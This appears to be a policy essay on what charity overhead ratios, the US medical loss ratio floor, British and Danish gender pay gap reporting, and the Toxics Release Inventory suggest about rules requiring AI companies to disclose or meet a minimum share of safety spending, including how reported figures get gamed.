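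Charity Navigator (2023) dropped administrative and fundraising expense ratios from its scores in September 2023, ten years after the letter. It did not list the programme expense ratio among the measures it was removing, although that ratio gives the same information as the other two combined. The system it introduced in 2026 uses 49 measures in four groups: finance and accountability, impact, leadership and planning, and culture and compensation (*Giving with Confidence*, 2026). Charities can also report what their programmes achieved and what each result cost. They must state whether each figure is a guess, an estimate or a direct measurement, and estimates and measurements earn more credit than guesses, according to the *Spring 2026 Rating Methodology Update* (2026).

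The Alliance kept its 65 percent standard after 2013. It is one of 20 standards, which also cover matters such as boards and honest appeals, and the Alliance began revising all of them in 2025. Among national charities that gave it information, the share meeting every standard rose from 56 percent in 2010 to 75 percent in 2022. The Alliance sees this as a sign of better practice, but accepts that charities may only have become more familiar with the requirements, and that some charities that fail stop providing information.

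Broader ratings may weaken directors' oversight of management. The Telfer School of Management's *Getting to the bottom of financial disclosure issues in the not-for-profit sector* describes an experiment with 189 nonprofit directors. The directors monitored management less when they thought donors were considering both financial and other results, and more when the charity disclosed its expenses in greater detail. An AI company's board might likewise monitor management more if the company disclosed a detailed breakdown of its safety spending.

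### What the ratio still catches

Styron thinks the letter understated the ratio's usefulness by treating extreme cases as rare. She points to a 2021 case in which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state agencies accused a group of fundraising companies of making more than 1.3 billion calls and keeping as much as 90 cents of each dollar donated. She also doubts that raters can replace the ratio with measures of impact, because checking 10,000 charities for even three hours each would take 30,000 hours, and a charity that misses its goals can redefine them. She accepts that nobody should choose one charity over another because its overhead is 21 percent rather than 23 percent.

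The Cancer Fund of America spent more than 55 percent of its $17 million budget on fundraising in 2005, and CFO (2007) reported that Charity Navigator had given it one star out of four. In 2015, the FTC and the states accused it and three related charities of taking more than $187 million from donors and spending the overwhelming majority on the people who ran them, their families and friends, and fundraisers. Donors could have avoided the charity by checking its rating, but many evidently did not.

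Consumerist's *4 Cancer Charities Accused Of Swindling Donors Out Of $187 Million* (2015) reports that the complaint accused the charities of hiding their high costs by falsely reporting more than $223 million in donated goods sent abroad. Reporting donated goods can greatly reduce a charity's overhead ratio. For example, a charity that spends $9 million on overhead and $1 million on programmes has a ratio of 90 percent. If it also reports receiving and giving away $20 million of medicine, its ratio falls to 30 percent.

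### Why AI companies would widen the category

Charities try to keep costs from being reported as overhead because donors want overhead to be low. Most people reading an AI company's safety share would want it to be high, so companies would try to count as much as they could as safety spending. For example, a company could add some safety tests to a large capabilities experiment and count half the experiment as safety research, much as the heart charity did with its letters.

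The starvation cycle would be less of a danger, because disclosure would push companies to spend more on safety, the activity the public cares about. Work left out of the definition of safety would be at risk. If security did not count as safety, a company under pressure to raise its safety share might move money from security to alignment research even when a stolen model was the greater risk.

Competition could also make it hard for organisations to keep their accounting honest. One of the nine organisations that Hager and colleagues visited planned to change how it allocated costs because similar agencies were reporting lower overhead. Anthropic left mixed-purpose work out of its 6 percent figure. If a rival included such work and reported 18 percent, Anthropic would have a strong reason to include it too, and both companies' figures would then be less informative.

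Lawmakers could adapt the rule on joint costs as a partial remedy. They could let a company count part of its mixed work in the safety figure under specific conditions, rather than excluding all of it, and require the company to publish the total cost of that work and the portion it counted as safety. They could also require staff to record their time during the year rather than reconstruct it afterwards.

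## The spending ratio required of American health insurers

Since 2011, the Affordable Care Act has required most American health insurers to spend at least 80 or 85 percent of their premiums on medical care and on improving its quality. Insurers that spend less must refund their customers, a stronger penalty than the lower rating a charity may receive for a poor overhead ratio. Insurers below the minimum raised their ratios, mostly by paying out more for care rather than charging less.

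### How the floor works

The law calls the figure the medical loss ratio, because insurers traditionally describe the claims they pay as losses. The formula comes from the Code of Federal Regulations' *Formula for calculating an issuer's medical loss ratio*, and insurers may subtract taxes and regulatory fees from their premiums before dividing:

medical loss ratio = (medical claims + quality improvement costs) ÷ (premiums − taxes and fees)

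The floor is 80 percent for plans sold to individuals and small employers and 85 percent for plans sold to large employers (McGough, Ortaliza and Cox, *2026 Medical Loss Ratio Rebates*, 2026). If an insurer collects $100 million from individual customers and spends $79 million on their care, it falls one percentage point short and owes them $1 million. Rebates depend on a three-year average, and each insurer has a separate ratio for each state and type of customer, so a high ratio in Ohio cannot make up for a low one in Texas. The floor does not apply when employers pay their workers' medical bills themselves, as they do for about two-thirds of people with insurance through work.

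*Regulating Markups in U.S. Health Insurance* (Cicala, Lieber and Marone, 2018) reports that 29 states had a minimum ratio before 2011, but the median minimum was only 65 percent. Regulators rarely enforced these rules. They used insurers' forecasts to approve premiums and did not check the actual results afterwards. The organisation of state insurance regulators also published insurers' claims and premiums, so anyone who obtained the data could work out a rough ratio. Yet the ratios of insurers in the individual market hardly changed between 2005 and 2010, when 52 percent of customers had an insurer with a ratio below 80 percent. By 2013, two years after the federal minimum and its rebates took effect, that share had fallen to 30 percent.

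### Higher claims instead of lower premiums

Congress put the floor in a section of the Act entitled "Bringing Down the Cost of Health Coverage". An insurer can reach a minimum ratio by charging less, but it can also do so by spending more. Suppose an insurer collects $100 per customer and spends only $72 on care. If it keeps the same customers, its options might look like this:

| | Before the floor | Pay the rebate | Cut premiums | Let claims rise |
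|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premium | $100 | $100 | $90 | $100 |
| Medical claims | $72 | $72 | $72 | $80 |
| Rebate | none | $8 | none | none |
| Administration | $12 | $12 | $12 | $9 |
| Profit | $16 | $8 | $6 | $11 |
| Ratio | 72% | 72% | 80% | 80% |

The insurer earns more by letting claims rise than by complying in either of the other ways. It used to spend part of its administrative budget on bargaining with hospitals and checking whether treatments were necessary. An insurer below the floor has no reason to do this work, because it pays for the work and customers receive the savings as rebates. The insurer cuts the work, saving $3 on administration, and lets claims rise by $8. Customers pay the same premium and may get either more care or the same care at higher prices, and the ratio is 80 percent in both cases.

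To see how insurers responded to the floor, Cicala and colleagues (2019) followed 184 insurers in the individual market from 2005 to 2013, counting a company separately in each state. They compared insurers whose average ratio in 2006–2010 was below the floor with those that already met it or were exempt, before and after the floor took effect. They stopped in 2013 because much larger changes to the insurance market began the next year.

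The low-ratio insurers raised their ratios by about 7.3 percentage points relative to the others, nearly closing an average gap of about 8 points. Their claims per customer rose about 7 percent above what earlier trends and the comparison group would have predicted, with the increase growing from about 5 percent in 2011 to 11 percent by 2013. Premiums were about 2.5 percent lower over the three years, but that difference could easily have been chance. After accounting for how far each insurer had been below the floor, the researchers found a clear cut in premiums in 2011, but it shrank afterwards and was no longer statistically significant. Among plans sold to employers, claims rose about 2 percent, but this estimate is imprecise and comes from data that combined small and large employers.

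Claims at the low-ratio insurers probably didn't rise just because these insurers gained sicker customers. Other parts of the Act took effect at about the same time, including a rule that let young adults stay on their parents' insurance until they were 26, but young adults usually cost less to insure. Even if enrolment had grown by 20 percent, near the upper limit of what the data allow, the new customers would have had to cost 42 percent more than existing ones to explain the increase.

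The study does not show whether customers were worse off. Cicala and colleagues think insurers probably combined more generous coverage with less effort to control costs, but their data did not include the terms of each plan. More generous coverage and higher prices for the same operations raise the ratio by the same amount, but the coverage could be worth the extra money to people whose old plans paid for very little, while the higher prices would benefit only the hospitals and doctors.

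### What insurers counted as quality improvement

Insurers may count spending on quality improvement toward the floor, so that it does not discourage useful services such as helping patients manage a chronic disease. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Activities that improve health care quality* requires these activities to be based on accepted medical evidence and to improve health in objectively measurable ways. It lists 14 exclusions, including marketing, fraud prevention, arranging contracts with hospitals and anything designed primarily to control costs.

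For its first decade, the regulation did not specify how closely a cost had to relate to one of these activities. According to the Federal Register (2022), the government's official journal, federal examiners found that some insurers counted only direct costs, such as the salaries of staff who did the work, while others added overhead, marketing, lobbying and the profits of outside contractors. Some even counted the cost of calculating their quality improvement costs. Where examiners found indirect costs, those costs had inflated reported quality improvement spending by 33 to 50 percent.

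Some insurers also paid doctors and hospitals "bonuses" whenever the insurer's ratio fell below the floor, then counted the payments as medical claims. This was especially tempting when one company owned both the insurer and the hospital, because an insurer that owed its customers $1 million could pay the hospital instead and the owner would lose nothing. In some cases the bonus went to the parent company and never reached anyone who treated patients.

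Starting with reports for 2017, insurers did not have to itemise their quality improvement costs. They could instead count a flat 0.8 percent of premiums, regardless of what they had spent. A federal court struck down that option in March 2021.

In 2022 the government tightened both definitions. Bonuses now count only if they depend on measurable clinical or quality standards, and quality improvement costs count only if they relate directly to the activity. An insurer can include a nurse's salary and benefits for the hours the nurse spends on quality improvement, but not a share of the office rent or of the cost of ordinary software that the nurse also uses for other work. CMS's *HHS Notice of Benefit and Payment Parameters for 2023 Final Rule* (2022) also excludes the cost of mainframe computers that mainly process claims. In 2024, CMS extended the ban on counting indirect costs to private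 plans that provide Medicaid. The accounting firm Myers and Stauffer said this change would make plans easier to compare.

Insurers can also overstate the claims themselves. An insurer files its report before it has received every bill for the year's treatment, so it has to estimate the rest. Eastman, Eckles and Van Buskirk (2018), in *Accounting-Based Regulation*, compared insurers' first estimates under the Act with later revisions and found that insurers facing rebates tended to overestimate at first, according to Fisher College of Business' *Health insurers are over-reporting the cost of benefits*. They inferred that about 14 percent of insurers with a reason to exaggerate did so, and that errors in the estimates reduced rebates by roughly 10 percent, or about $400 million across the industry over five years. They could not tell which insurers had exaggerated and which had made honest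 mistakes. Plummer and Wempe (2021) also found that plans overstated their claims when they would otherwise have missed the floor.

These manipulations were fairly small compared with the rise in actual claims, which accounted for most of the increase in the ratio. Quality improvement costs made up only about 1 percent of premiums, so doubling them would add about one percentage point to an insurer's ratio. The government estimated that its tighter definitions would return about $62 million a year to customers through larger rebates or lower premiums. Reclassification and overstated estimates helped some insurers avoid rebates, but Cicala and colleagues concluded that relabelling could not explain their results.

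### The case for the floor

The most visible benefit of the floor is $14.4 billion in rebates between 2012 and 2025. In 2025, insurers owed $1.6 billion in rebates for 8.6 million people, an average of $233 per person with an individual plan. In July 2026, McGough and colleagues expected insurers to pay about $759 million that year.

Rebates also protect customers when insurers set prices too high in uncertain times. Insurers raised premiums steeply in 2018, after the federal government stopped reimbursing them for discounts they had to give poorer customers. The increases proved larger than necessary and, together with low use of medical care early in the pandemic, led to record rebates of $2.5 billion in 2020 and $2.1 billion in 2021. The floor has less effect when claims rise faster than premiums. Insurers in the individual market spent an average of 93 percent of premiums on claims in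 2025.

The evidence on administrative costs is weaker and harder to interpret. Cicala and colleagues estimated that these costs fell by around 13 percent at low-ratio insurers relative to others, but they had only one year of data from before the rule, and most of the difference had disappeared by 2013. Supporters of the rule could see lower administrative costs as less waste, but insurers may have saved some of the money by cutting back on the bargaining and checking that had kept claims down.

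CMS has claimed further savings by estimating what insurers would have charged for their current claims at their old, lower ratios. In the example above, an insurer with $80 of claims and a 72 percent ratio would have charged about $111, so its $100 premium appears to save customers $11. But the insurer also charged $100 before the floor, when its claims were $72. CMS's estimate assumes that claims would have risen anyway, although the floor may have caused the increase.

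There is little sign that insurers already well above the minimum cut their ratios towards it, and some of them competed with insurers that were raising theirs. This is mildly reassuring for anyone who fears that requiring a minimum share of spending on safety would encourage the most careful AI companies to do less.

### A minimum safety share for AI companies

AI companies could meet a safety minimum, such as the 25 percent of compute that ptd proposed, with low-value work more easily than insurers can meet theirs. Most of the spending that counts toward an insurer's ratio goes to outside doctors and hospitals, who send bills. An AI company would do nearly all of its safety work itself and decide what counts as safety, as insurers do with quality improvement. If it inflated its safety spending by 41.5 percent, the midpoint of the range federal examiners found for insurers' quality improvement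 costs, a reported share of 25 percent would actually be about 18 percent.

Even with honest accounting, a spending floor could lead to waste. Suppose a company uses 1,000 units of research compute, 250 of them for safety, and one set of safety tests takes 100 units. A researcher finds a way to get the same results with 10 units. The company now uses 160 of 910 units for safety, so its share falls from 25 to less than 18 percent. To return to a 25 percent floor without cutting other research, it must use another 90 units for safety. It could run a promising new experiment, but repeating the old tests nine times would also satisfy the law. Like the insurer that saves money on hospital bills, the company would gain nothing under the rule from becoming more efficient.

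A floor could still be useful if companies met part of it with poor safety work. At 25 percent, every three units of other research would require one unit of safety work, so the same amount of capabilities research would require about a third more compute in total. That might slow capabilities research, and some of the additional safety work would probably be good. Supporters of a floor would have to decide whether they wanted it mainly to increase safety research or to slow capabilities research. A cap on capabilities research would do the latter without encouraging companies to waste compute.

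Lawmakers could also copy the rebate by letting a company pay its shortfall into a fund for independent safety research. Outsiders would choose the research, and a company that had run out of good ideas could pay into the fund instead of repeating old tests. But many companies would rather spend the money internally on projects that also improved their products, just as some insurers preferred to pay an affiliated hospital.

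The definition of safety would matter far more under a spending floor than under a disclosure mandate. The imaginary developer with a $10 billion research budget would meet a 20 percent floor on the broadest definition and fall $1.6 billion short on the narrowest. The company would therefore challenge every exclusion, and regulators would need detailed rules on shared equipment, staff who do several jobs and payments to related companies. The insurers' rules needed major revisions after eleven years, even though medical claims are much easier to define than AI safety.

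Regulators would also need more than the final percentage. Insurers report their total bonuses for each state and market but do not have to describe the individual bonus schemes, and the Federal Register notes that this makes abuses hard to spot. Medicare Advantage, private insurance for people eligible for Medicare, has its own 85 percent floor. CMS (2022) reinstated the program's detailed reporting requirements from 2014–2017, replacing rules that required only the percentage and any money owed. An AI regulator could audit each of the few frontier developers every year. It could also recover the money whenever later figures showed that a company had missed the floor, as Eastman and colleagues suggest for insurers.

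## Gender pay gap reports in Britain and Denmark

Britain requires large employers to publish how women's pay compares with men's, but not to close the gap. Employers with a large gap owe no refunds, unlike American health insurers that miss their minimum ratio. Denmark's milder law requires firms to give similar figures only to their own employees. Economists have compared firms covered by each law with slightly smaller, exempt firms. In both countries the gap narrowed after reporting began, mainly because men's pay grew more slowly, which was not what most supporters had hoped for.

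### One formula, one deadline and one database

The British regulations date from February 2017 and apply to employers with at least 250 staff. Each employer calculates its figures from pay on a fixed date in spring and has a year to publish them on its own website and in a government database. According to Blundell, Duchini and colleagues (2024), in *Pay Transparency and Gender Equality*, the rule covers about 10,500 firms a year. They make up only 0.4 percent of British firms but account for 40 percent of employment. The best-known figure is the median gap in hourly pay:

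median pay gap = (median man's hourly pay − median woman's hourly pay) ÷ median man's hourly pay

If the median man earns £20 and the median woman £17, the gap is 15 percent. Employers also publish the gap in mean pay, the median and mean gaps in bonuses, the shares of men and women who receive a bonus, and the share of women in each quarter of the workforce, ranked by pay. The figures are not adjusted for the jobs people do. An airline with mostly male pilots and mostly female cabin crew would have a large gap even if it paid men and women equally for the same work.

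Before the rule, outsiders had almost nothing to compare. In a government survey of 855 firms with at least 150 staff, only a third had ever calculated their pay gap and 3 percent had published it. Afterwards, anyone could look up two employers in the same database, and both were required to use the same formula and date. Anthropic, by contrast, chose its own definition of safety and which week in July to use.

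The common deadline also concentrated public attention. Google searches for "gender pay gap" jumped around the first deadline in April 2018 and rose again at later ones, and newspapers named the employers with the largest gaps. The House of Commons Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy Committee's *Gender pay gap reporting* (2018) concluded that there was a strong case for starting all employers at once, but that they could later move the figures into their annual reports. The committee also suspected that many employers had waited so that their figures would come out alongside everyone else's. Only 1,691 employers had reported by the start of March 2018, but 9,718 had done so by 4 April. A handful of AI developers reporting on the same day would be too few for any of them to go unnoticed in this way.

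### Slower growth in men's pay

To find out whether the rule changed pay, Blundell and colleagues used an official survey that follows 1 percent of British workers. They compared employees' pay from 2013 to 2021 at firms with 250 to 300 staff and firms just below the cutoff. They classified firms by their size in 2015, before the government announced the cutoff, so a firm could not affect the comparison by shrinking to avoid the rule.

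Before reporting began, men in the larger firms earned about £16 an hour and women £2.58 less, a gap of 16 percent. The rule narrowed the gap by about 3 percentage points, or 19 percent of its original size. Men's pay was 2.9 percent lower than it would have been without the rule, and women's pay did not change measurably. Men's bonuses grew more slowly and fewer men seem to have been promoted, but employers did not cut their pay. When the government suspended reporting in 2020 because of the pandemic, the estimated effect shrank slightly.

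The evidence on men's pay is stronger than the evidence on the gap. The estimate for the gap lost statistical significance when the researchers compared firms within 60, 90 or 100 employees of the cutoff instead of 50, or classified firms by their size in 2014. The estimate for men's pay remained significant in all these checks. The researchers also could not rule out that firms below the cutoff had raised women's pay to compete for staff, which would have hidden a benefit to women at firms above it.

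The main estimates follow people who stayed with the same employer. When the estimates also included people joining and leaving, the pay gap narrowed less and the change was no longer statistically significant. This may help explain why the published figures hardly moved. The average employer's median gap was 12 percent in the first year and stayed between 12 and 13 percent, while the mean gap fell only from about 14 to 13 percent by 2022–23. After five years, men earned more on average at 79.5 percent of companies, up from 77.2 percent in 2017, according to a Financial Times count reported by Raconteur. Someone who looked only at the published figures could reasonably have concluded that the rule had failed.

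Denmark's law, passed in 2006, requires firms with at least 35 employees to give their staff pay statistics by sex and occupation. *Do Firms Respond to Gender Pay Gap Transparency?* (Bennedsen, Simintzi and colleagues, 2022) compared these firms with slightly smaller ones before and after the law. The gap fell by 2 percentage points, or 13 percent of its earlier level, again mainly because men's pay grew more slowly. Daniel Wolfenzon, one of the researchers, told Verdict that this surprised them because they had expected women's pay to grow faster. Total pay rose more slowly at the reporting firms, but productivity also suffered. His co-author Margarita Tsoutsoura could not say why, but suggested that the figures might have made women or men less satisfied with their jobs.

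The Danish result shows that a report can affect pay without being made public. However, Andreas Gulyas, Sebastian Seitz and Sourav Sinha found no effect from a 2011 Austrian law that also kept the figures inside firms. Blundell and colleagues suspect that publicity makes such laws more effective, and point to a Canadian law that made the salaries of highly paid university staff public and narrowed the gap there. The four countries differ in many other ways, so comparing them is a weak test of whether publicity matters.

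### Whether the public reacted

The most direct British evidence about reputation comes from the polling company YouGov, which ranked 1,342 brands in 2018 and 2019. It ranked them separately by women's impressions and by whether workers said they would feel proud or embarrassed to work for each brand. Blundell and colleagues matched about 70 percent of the brands to employers' published pay gaps and allowed for lasting differences between companies. When a company's gap grew by one standard deviation, a common measure of how widely figures vary, the company ranked about nine places lower among women and about ten among workers.

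A drop of ten places out of 1,342 is small, and YouGov had no rankings from before the rule for comparison. The workers' ranking is also only a rough guide to what job seekers will do, because someone who would be embarrassed to work somewhere may still accept a good offer. The rule did not measurably change how many people the covered firms hired or what share of them were women. Some evidence suggested that more women left, but this result did not hold in all the researchers' checks.

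Firms that cared more about their public image may have responded more strongly. Those that had spent an above-average share of their sales on advertising closed up to 34 percent of their pay gap, while the others closed none of it. But the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. If comparison with rivals had shamed employers into acting, those with the largest published gaps should have improved the most, but they did not clearly do so.

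The British study offers little guidance on investors. Slower growth in men's pay could have raised profits, and unhappy staff could have reduced them, but the researchers lacked the data to tell whether either happened.

### Impossible figures and light enforcement

Many early reports were wrong. In December 2017 the Financial Times examined the first 322 and found that more than 5 percent contained statistically improbable figures, according to Personnel Today. Sixteen employers had reported mean and median gaps of exactly zero. The fashion company Hugo Boss revised its figures to show large pay gaps after the newspaper questioned them. Marriott (2018), in *The three most common mistakes made in gender pay gap reports*, estimated that between 9 and 17 percent of the first year's data was wrong.

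One employer reported a gap of 121 percent. The Royal Statistical Society's *Better Data for Fairer Employment* pointed out that this would mean its median woman earned minus 21 pence for every pound the median man earned. Other mistakes were harder to see. The official instructions told employers to find the pay rate "in the middle of the range", which some could take to mean halfway between the lowest and highest wages. If both women's and men's wages at a firm ranged from £10 to £50 an hour, this method would give a median of £30 for each and a gap of zero, even if most of the women earned £12.

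Journalists and statisticians could catch some errors because employers had to publish several figures that should be consistent with each other. Suppose women make up 90 percent of the lower-paid half of a workforce and 10 percent of the higher-paid half. The median woman must be in the lower half and the median man in the upper half, so the employer cannot truthfully report that its median woman earns more than its median man. The regulator, the Equality and Human Rights Commission, now looks for such contradictions, sudden changes from year to year and figures that seem "too perfect", according to Lewis Silkin's *Gender pay gap reporting enforcement* (2026). Outsiders could run several checks of this kind on an AI company that published a table of chip-hours, staff and spending by type of work, but none on a company that published only its safety share.

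Corrections have depended mostly on letters to employers. In 2019 the Equality and Human Rights Commission said it would contact employers with implausible data and make them resubmit inaccurate figures. It queried the accuracy of 30 employers' data in 2024 and 42 in 2025, out of about 11,000 that report. In *Tackling suspect gender pay gap data*, Oliver Varney, who leads the Commission's work on pay gaps, describes honest mistakes but accepts that some employers may falsify their data to hide a gap. The *RSS response to consultation on the Equality (Race and Disability) Bill*, from the Royal Statistical Society, was still asking in 2025 for automatic checks on the reporting website, which would have been an easy way to reject figures such as a gap of 121 percent.

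Getting employers to publish at all was easier. The commission estimated that 1,456 had missed the first deadline, but after it wrote to them, the government announced that every employer identified as covered had reported (*100% of UK employers publish gender pay gap data*). Between 2023 and 2025 the commission sent nearly 1,900 warning notices for missing reports and imposed no fines. Lawyers doubt that it can impose any, because the regulations do not explicitly provide for penalties.

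### Changing who counts

An employer can also narrow an accurately calculated gap without paying any woman more. Suppose it employs 60 women as cleaners at £12 an hour and 50 as engineers at £25. The median woman is a cleaner. If the employer transfers 20 cleaners to an outside contractor, the median woman is now an engineer, so women's median hourly pay rises from £12 to £25 although every woman earns what she did before. The Royal Statistical Society warned of this kind of outsourcing, and the Institute of Economic Affairs objected in *Gender Pay Gap Reporting* (2018) that the measure rewards employers for hiring fewer women into junior jobs.

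Blundell and colleagues found that women at covered firms became less likely to work in the lowest-paid third of occupations. Firms may have hired or promoted women into better-paid jobs, as the government hoped, or employed fewer women in low-paid ones. The point estimates for better-paid jobs are more consistent with the first explanation, but they are too imprecise to be conclusive.

The rules let law and accountancy firms leave partners, who are among the best-paid people there, out of the pay calculations because partners share in the profits instead of drawing a salary. The House of Commons committee complained that some leading professional firms had therefore understated gaps that were already large.

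### Two ways to raise a safety share

British and Danish employers could narrow their pay gaps by paying women more or by holding back men's pay, and either counted as progress in the published figure. Similarly, an AI company that uses 60 of its 1,000 units of research compute for safety could raise that share from 6 to 9 percent by doing more safety research or less of everything else.

| | Safety research | Other research | Safety share |
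|---|---|---|---|
| At present | 60 | 940 | 6% |
| Safety research grows | 93 | 940 | 9% |
| Other research shrinks | 60 | 607 | 9% |
| The company relabels 333 units of other research as product work | 60 | 607 | 9% |

Safety research grows by 55 percent in the second row and not at all in the third or fourth. The fourth is plain gaming, but people disagree about whether the third is an improvement. Those who think AI is advancing too fast to control would welcome a company cutting its capabilities research by a third, since the same safety researchers would have more time to work on each generation of models. Those who think the main problem is a lack of good safety research would see no improvement. Others would worry that a less careful rival would take the lead.

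The company could produce the third row's effect without cutting anything, just as British employers did not cut men's pay. If it had planned to double all its research but doubled only safety research and increased the rest by only half, its safety share would rise from 6 to nearly 8 percent. Lawmakers should therefore say in advance whether slower growth in other research would count as a success.

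AI companies may be less inclined to improve their ratio by holding back capabilities research than British employers were to improve theirs by holding back men's pay. An employer that holds back men's pay saves money and, if its competitors do the same, may lose few staff. A developer that holds back capabilities research also saves money but risks falling behind. It would probably lose less by adding some safety research or relabeling what it already does.

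Researchers would also struggle to tell whether an AI disclosure rule had worked. Blundell and colleagues had data on workers at nearly 6,000 firms, about half of them exempt from reporting, so they could detect an effect that barely showed in the published averages. A law covering every frontier developer would leave no similar companies for comparison. If the share of spending or staff devoted to safety rose after the law took effect, the cause might be the law, a frightening accident or a new monitoring system.

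## Public records of toxic releases and mine-safety violations

An AI company's reported safety share can improve without any real change, just as an employer's reported pay gap can. Two American disclosure mandates avoid part of this problem by requiring companies to report hazards instead of spending or staffing. The Toxics Release Inventory shows how many pounds of dangerous chemicals each factory releases. Section 1503 of the Dodd-Frank Act requires mining companies to tell their investors about safety violations and deaths. Supporters of disclosure often cite both as successes. The evidence for the mine rule is stronger, because researchers could compare mines whose owners had to disclose this information with mines whose owners did not.

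### How factories estimate their releases

In December 1984 a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, leaked about 40 tonnes of methyl isocyanate, a poisonous gas. The leak killed an estimated 2,000 people and injured 100,000. Soon afterwards a pesticide leak in West Virginia put 150 people in hospital. In 1986 Congress responded with the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act, which created the Toxics Release Inventory. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) runs the inventory and published the first figures in June 1989.

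A plant in a covered industry has to report if it has at least ten full-time employees and handles enough of a listed chemical. The threshold is more than 25,000 pounds a year for making or processing the chemical, and more than 10,000 pounds for other uses, such as cleaning machinery. The inventory began with manufacturers and about 300 chemicals. It later added power stations, mines and other industries, and the list of chemicals roughly doubled, to 581 according to *EPA Actions Could Reduce Environmental Information Available to Many Communities*, a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO. For each chemical, plants file either a detailed form or a short one certifying that they do not need to give the details. In December 2006 the EPA allowed more plants to use the short form.

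The reported figures can be rough. According to the National Academies, which advise the government on science, plants often calculate their releases from what they bought and sold instead of measuring what came out of the chimney. Suppose a paint factory buys 1,000,000 pounds of solvent and estimates that 950,000 pounds left the factory in cans of paint. It reports the other 50,000 pounds as released. If its estimate for the paint was only 2 percent too high, the true release was nearly 69,000 pounds, or 37 percent more than it reported. A better way of measuring the solvent in the paint could therefore change the reported release sharply even if the actual release stayed the same.

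### Share prices and the first reports

*Pollution as News* (Hamilton 1995) found that newspaper and magazine journalists were more likely to write about a company if it reported more pollution. Shares in the reporting companies also did worse than usual on the day the EPA released the first figures, and the companies lost an average of $4.1 million in market value.

*Information as Regulation* (Konar and Cohen 1997) found that the companies whose shares had fallen most that day later cut their emissions more than other companies in the same industry. Reported releases fell by 45 percent overall between 1988 and 1995, and Fung and O'Rourke (2000) and Wolf (1996) took this as evidence that disclosure is a valuable way to reduce pollution. Bui's *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions* describes it as a common belief that disclosure caused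 the decline in releases.

The timing is consistent with disclosure having reduced releases, but nobody knows how fast releases were falling before the inventory began, because it supplied the first national figures of this kind. Congress also tightened the rules on toxic air pollution in 1990. In a survey from the early 1990s, plants that had reduced their releases most often gave regulatory compliance and employees' health as their reasons. Companies whose shares fell furthest in 1989 may have been the ones investors expected regulators to pursue. If so, they would have had to cut their emissions even if the public had never seen the figures.

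Cohen (2001), in *Information as a Policy Instrument in Protecting the Environment*, still credited the inventory with real reductions, but wrote that nobody fully understood how it had caused them. Investors might sell a polluter's shares because they expect fines, clean-up bills and lost customers, or because they see the pollution as a sign of bad management. Several studies of oil spills, chemical spills and prosecutions suggested that share prices fell only by about as much as the penalties and clean-up would cost, which would mean the companies lost nothing more from a damaged reputation. Cohen warned that the inventory's success might not carry over to other disclosure programmes unless researchers worked out why it had succeeded.

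Other evidence points to pressure from neighbours and rivals. Cohen describes a study in which releases fell more in states where more people belonged to environmental organisations. Many corporate environmental managers told him that they watched competitors' figures closely to see how their own company ranked. An AI company would probably do the same with a rival's safety share. But it has no equivalent of the neighbours, because a badly tested model does not mainly endanger people living near the laboratory.

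### Comparing the reports with the air

The EPA also monitors chemicals in the air, so researchers can check what the plants report. De Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared the plants' reports with the monitor readings and found that when plants reported large drops, the readings did not always show similar reductions.

De Marchi and Hamilton also checked the first digits of the numbers for suspicious patterns. In many large sets of figures, about 30 percent of the numbers begin with a 1 and fewer than 5 percent begin with a 9, a pattern known as Benford's law. People who guess or invent figures tend to spread the first digits too evenly. The monitors' readings followed a similar declining pattern, but the plants' reports for lead and nitric acid did not. The researchers concluded that plants were not giving accurate estimates for these two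 heavily regulated chemicals.

Later work was more reassuring. Zahren, Iverson and colleagues (2014), in *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved*, applied Benford's law to lead reports and found that they had become more accurate. A more recent test of the inventory found no sign of widespread errors or manipulation. However, a test of first digits cannot detect every kind of false report. If every plant reported exactly half of what it released, only the monitors could reveal it, because dividing all the numbers by the same amount doesn't affect whether they follow Benford's law.

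Some errors make plants look worse than they are. Reporters at ProPublica, a nonprofit news organisation, once investigated figures in the inventory that seemed to show extremely dangerous emissions and found that the figures were false. These entries, in an inventory of more than 21,000 facilities, had been on the EPA's website without causing a public outcry or any enforcement. Publishing a figure evidently does not guarantee that anyone will question it, even when it suggests a serious threat to health.

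The EPA checks some reports each year by contacting plants with the largest increases or decreases, the largest releases to air or water, and the highest estimated risks. Plants that fail to report at all seem to be a smaller problem. An enforcement campaign in Minnesota found many of them, but they were mostly small polluters whose releases hardly changed the total.

### Disappearing below the threshold

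A plant can also lawfully stop reporting its releases to the inventory. Suppose a factory uses 10,500 pounds of a cleaning solvent a year, just over the federal reporting threshold of 10,000 pounds, and a fifth of it escapes into the air.

| | Solvent used (pounds) | Solvent released (pounds) | Release in the inventory (pounds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At present | 10,500 | 2,100 | 2,100 |
| The factory uses slightly less solvent | 9,900 | 1,980 | none |
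| The factory installs equipment that captures half the vapour | 10,500 | 1,050 | 1,050 |

The factory in the last row helps its neighbours far more than the one in the row above, but looks worse in the inventory. Anyone who adds up the inventory and treats missing reports as zero would count the other factory's slight reduction as eliminating 2,100 pounds of pollution.

Massachusetts law requires plants to report how much of each chemical they use as well as how much they release. The reporting form includes an optional question about why a plant has stopped reporting a chemical. Between 1990 and 1999, plants dropped a chemical from their reports 3,758 times and answered the question in about a third of these cases. In two-thirds of those answers, the plant said it still used the chemical, but in an amount below the reporting threshold.

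Bennear (2008), in *What do we really know?*, used the Massachusetts data to estimate how much of the reported decline in pollution had not happened. One extreme assumption was that a plant that stopped reporting a chemical had stopped releasing it. The other was that the plant kept releasing the last amount it had reported, year after year. Under the second assumption, as much as 40 percent of the reported decline in Massachusetts was not real. This assumption is extreme, but it has some support. When plants that had dropped below the reporting threshold later rose above it again, they reported slightly larger releases on average than before they dropped out.

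Rankings were even less accurate than the total. Dividing the state's plants into four equal groups, from cleanest to dirtiest, could have put up to 45 percent of them in the wrong group. This matters because journalists and campaigners use the inventory mainly to name the worst polluters.

Cohen points out that a company could also leave the top of a list of toxic releases by turning a polluting subsidiary into an independent supplier, so that the same chemicals would be reported under another name. An AI company could likewise hand a risky project to a partner that the disclosure rule did not cover.

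### How much of the fall survives

If Bennear's worst case for Massachusetts applied to the whole country, only 60 percent of the reported decline would be real, and a fall of 45 percent would shrink to about 27 percent. This is a rough illustration rather than a national estimate, because the Massachusetts records cover somewhat different years and the state had its own law to reduce the use of toxic chemicals. The adjustment also corrects only for the thresholds, not for bad estimates by plants that kept reporting.

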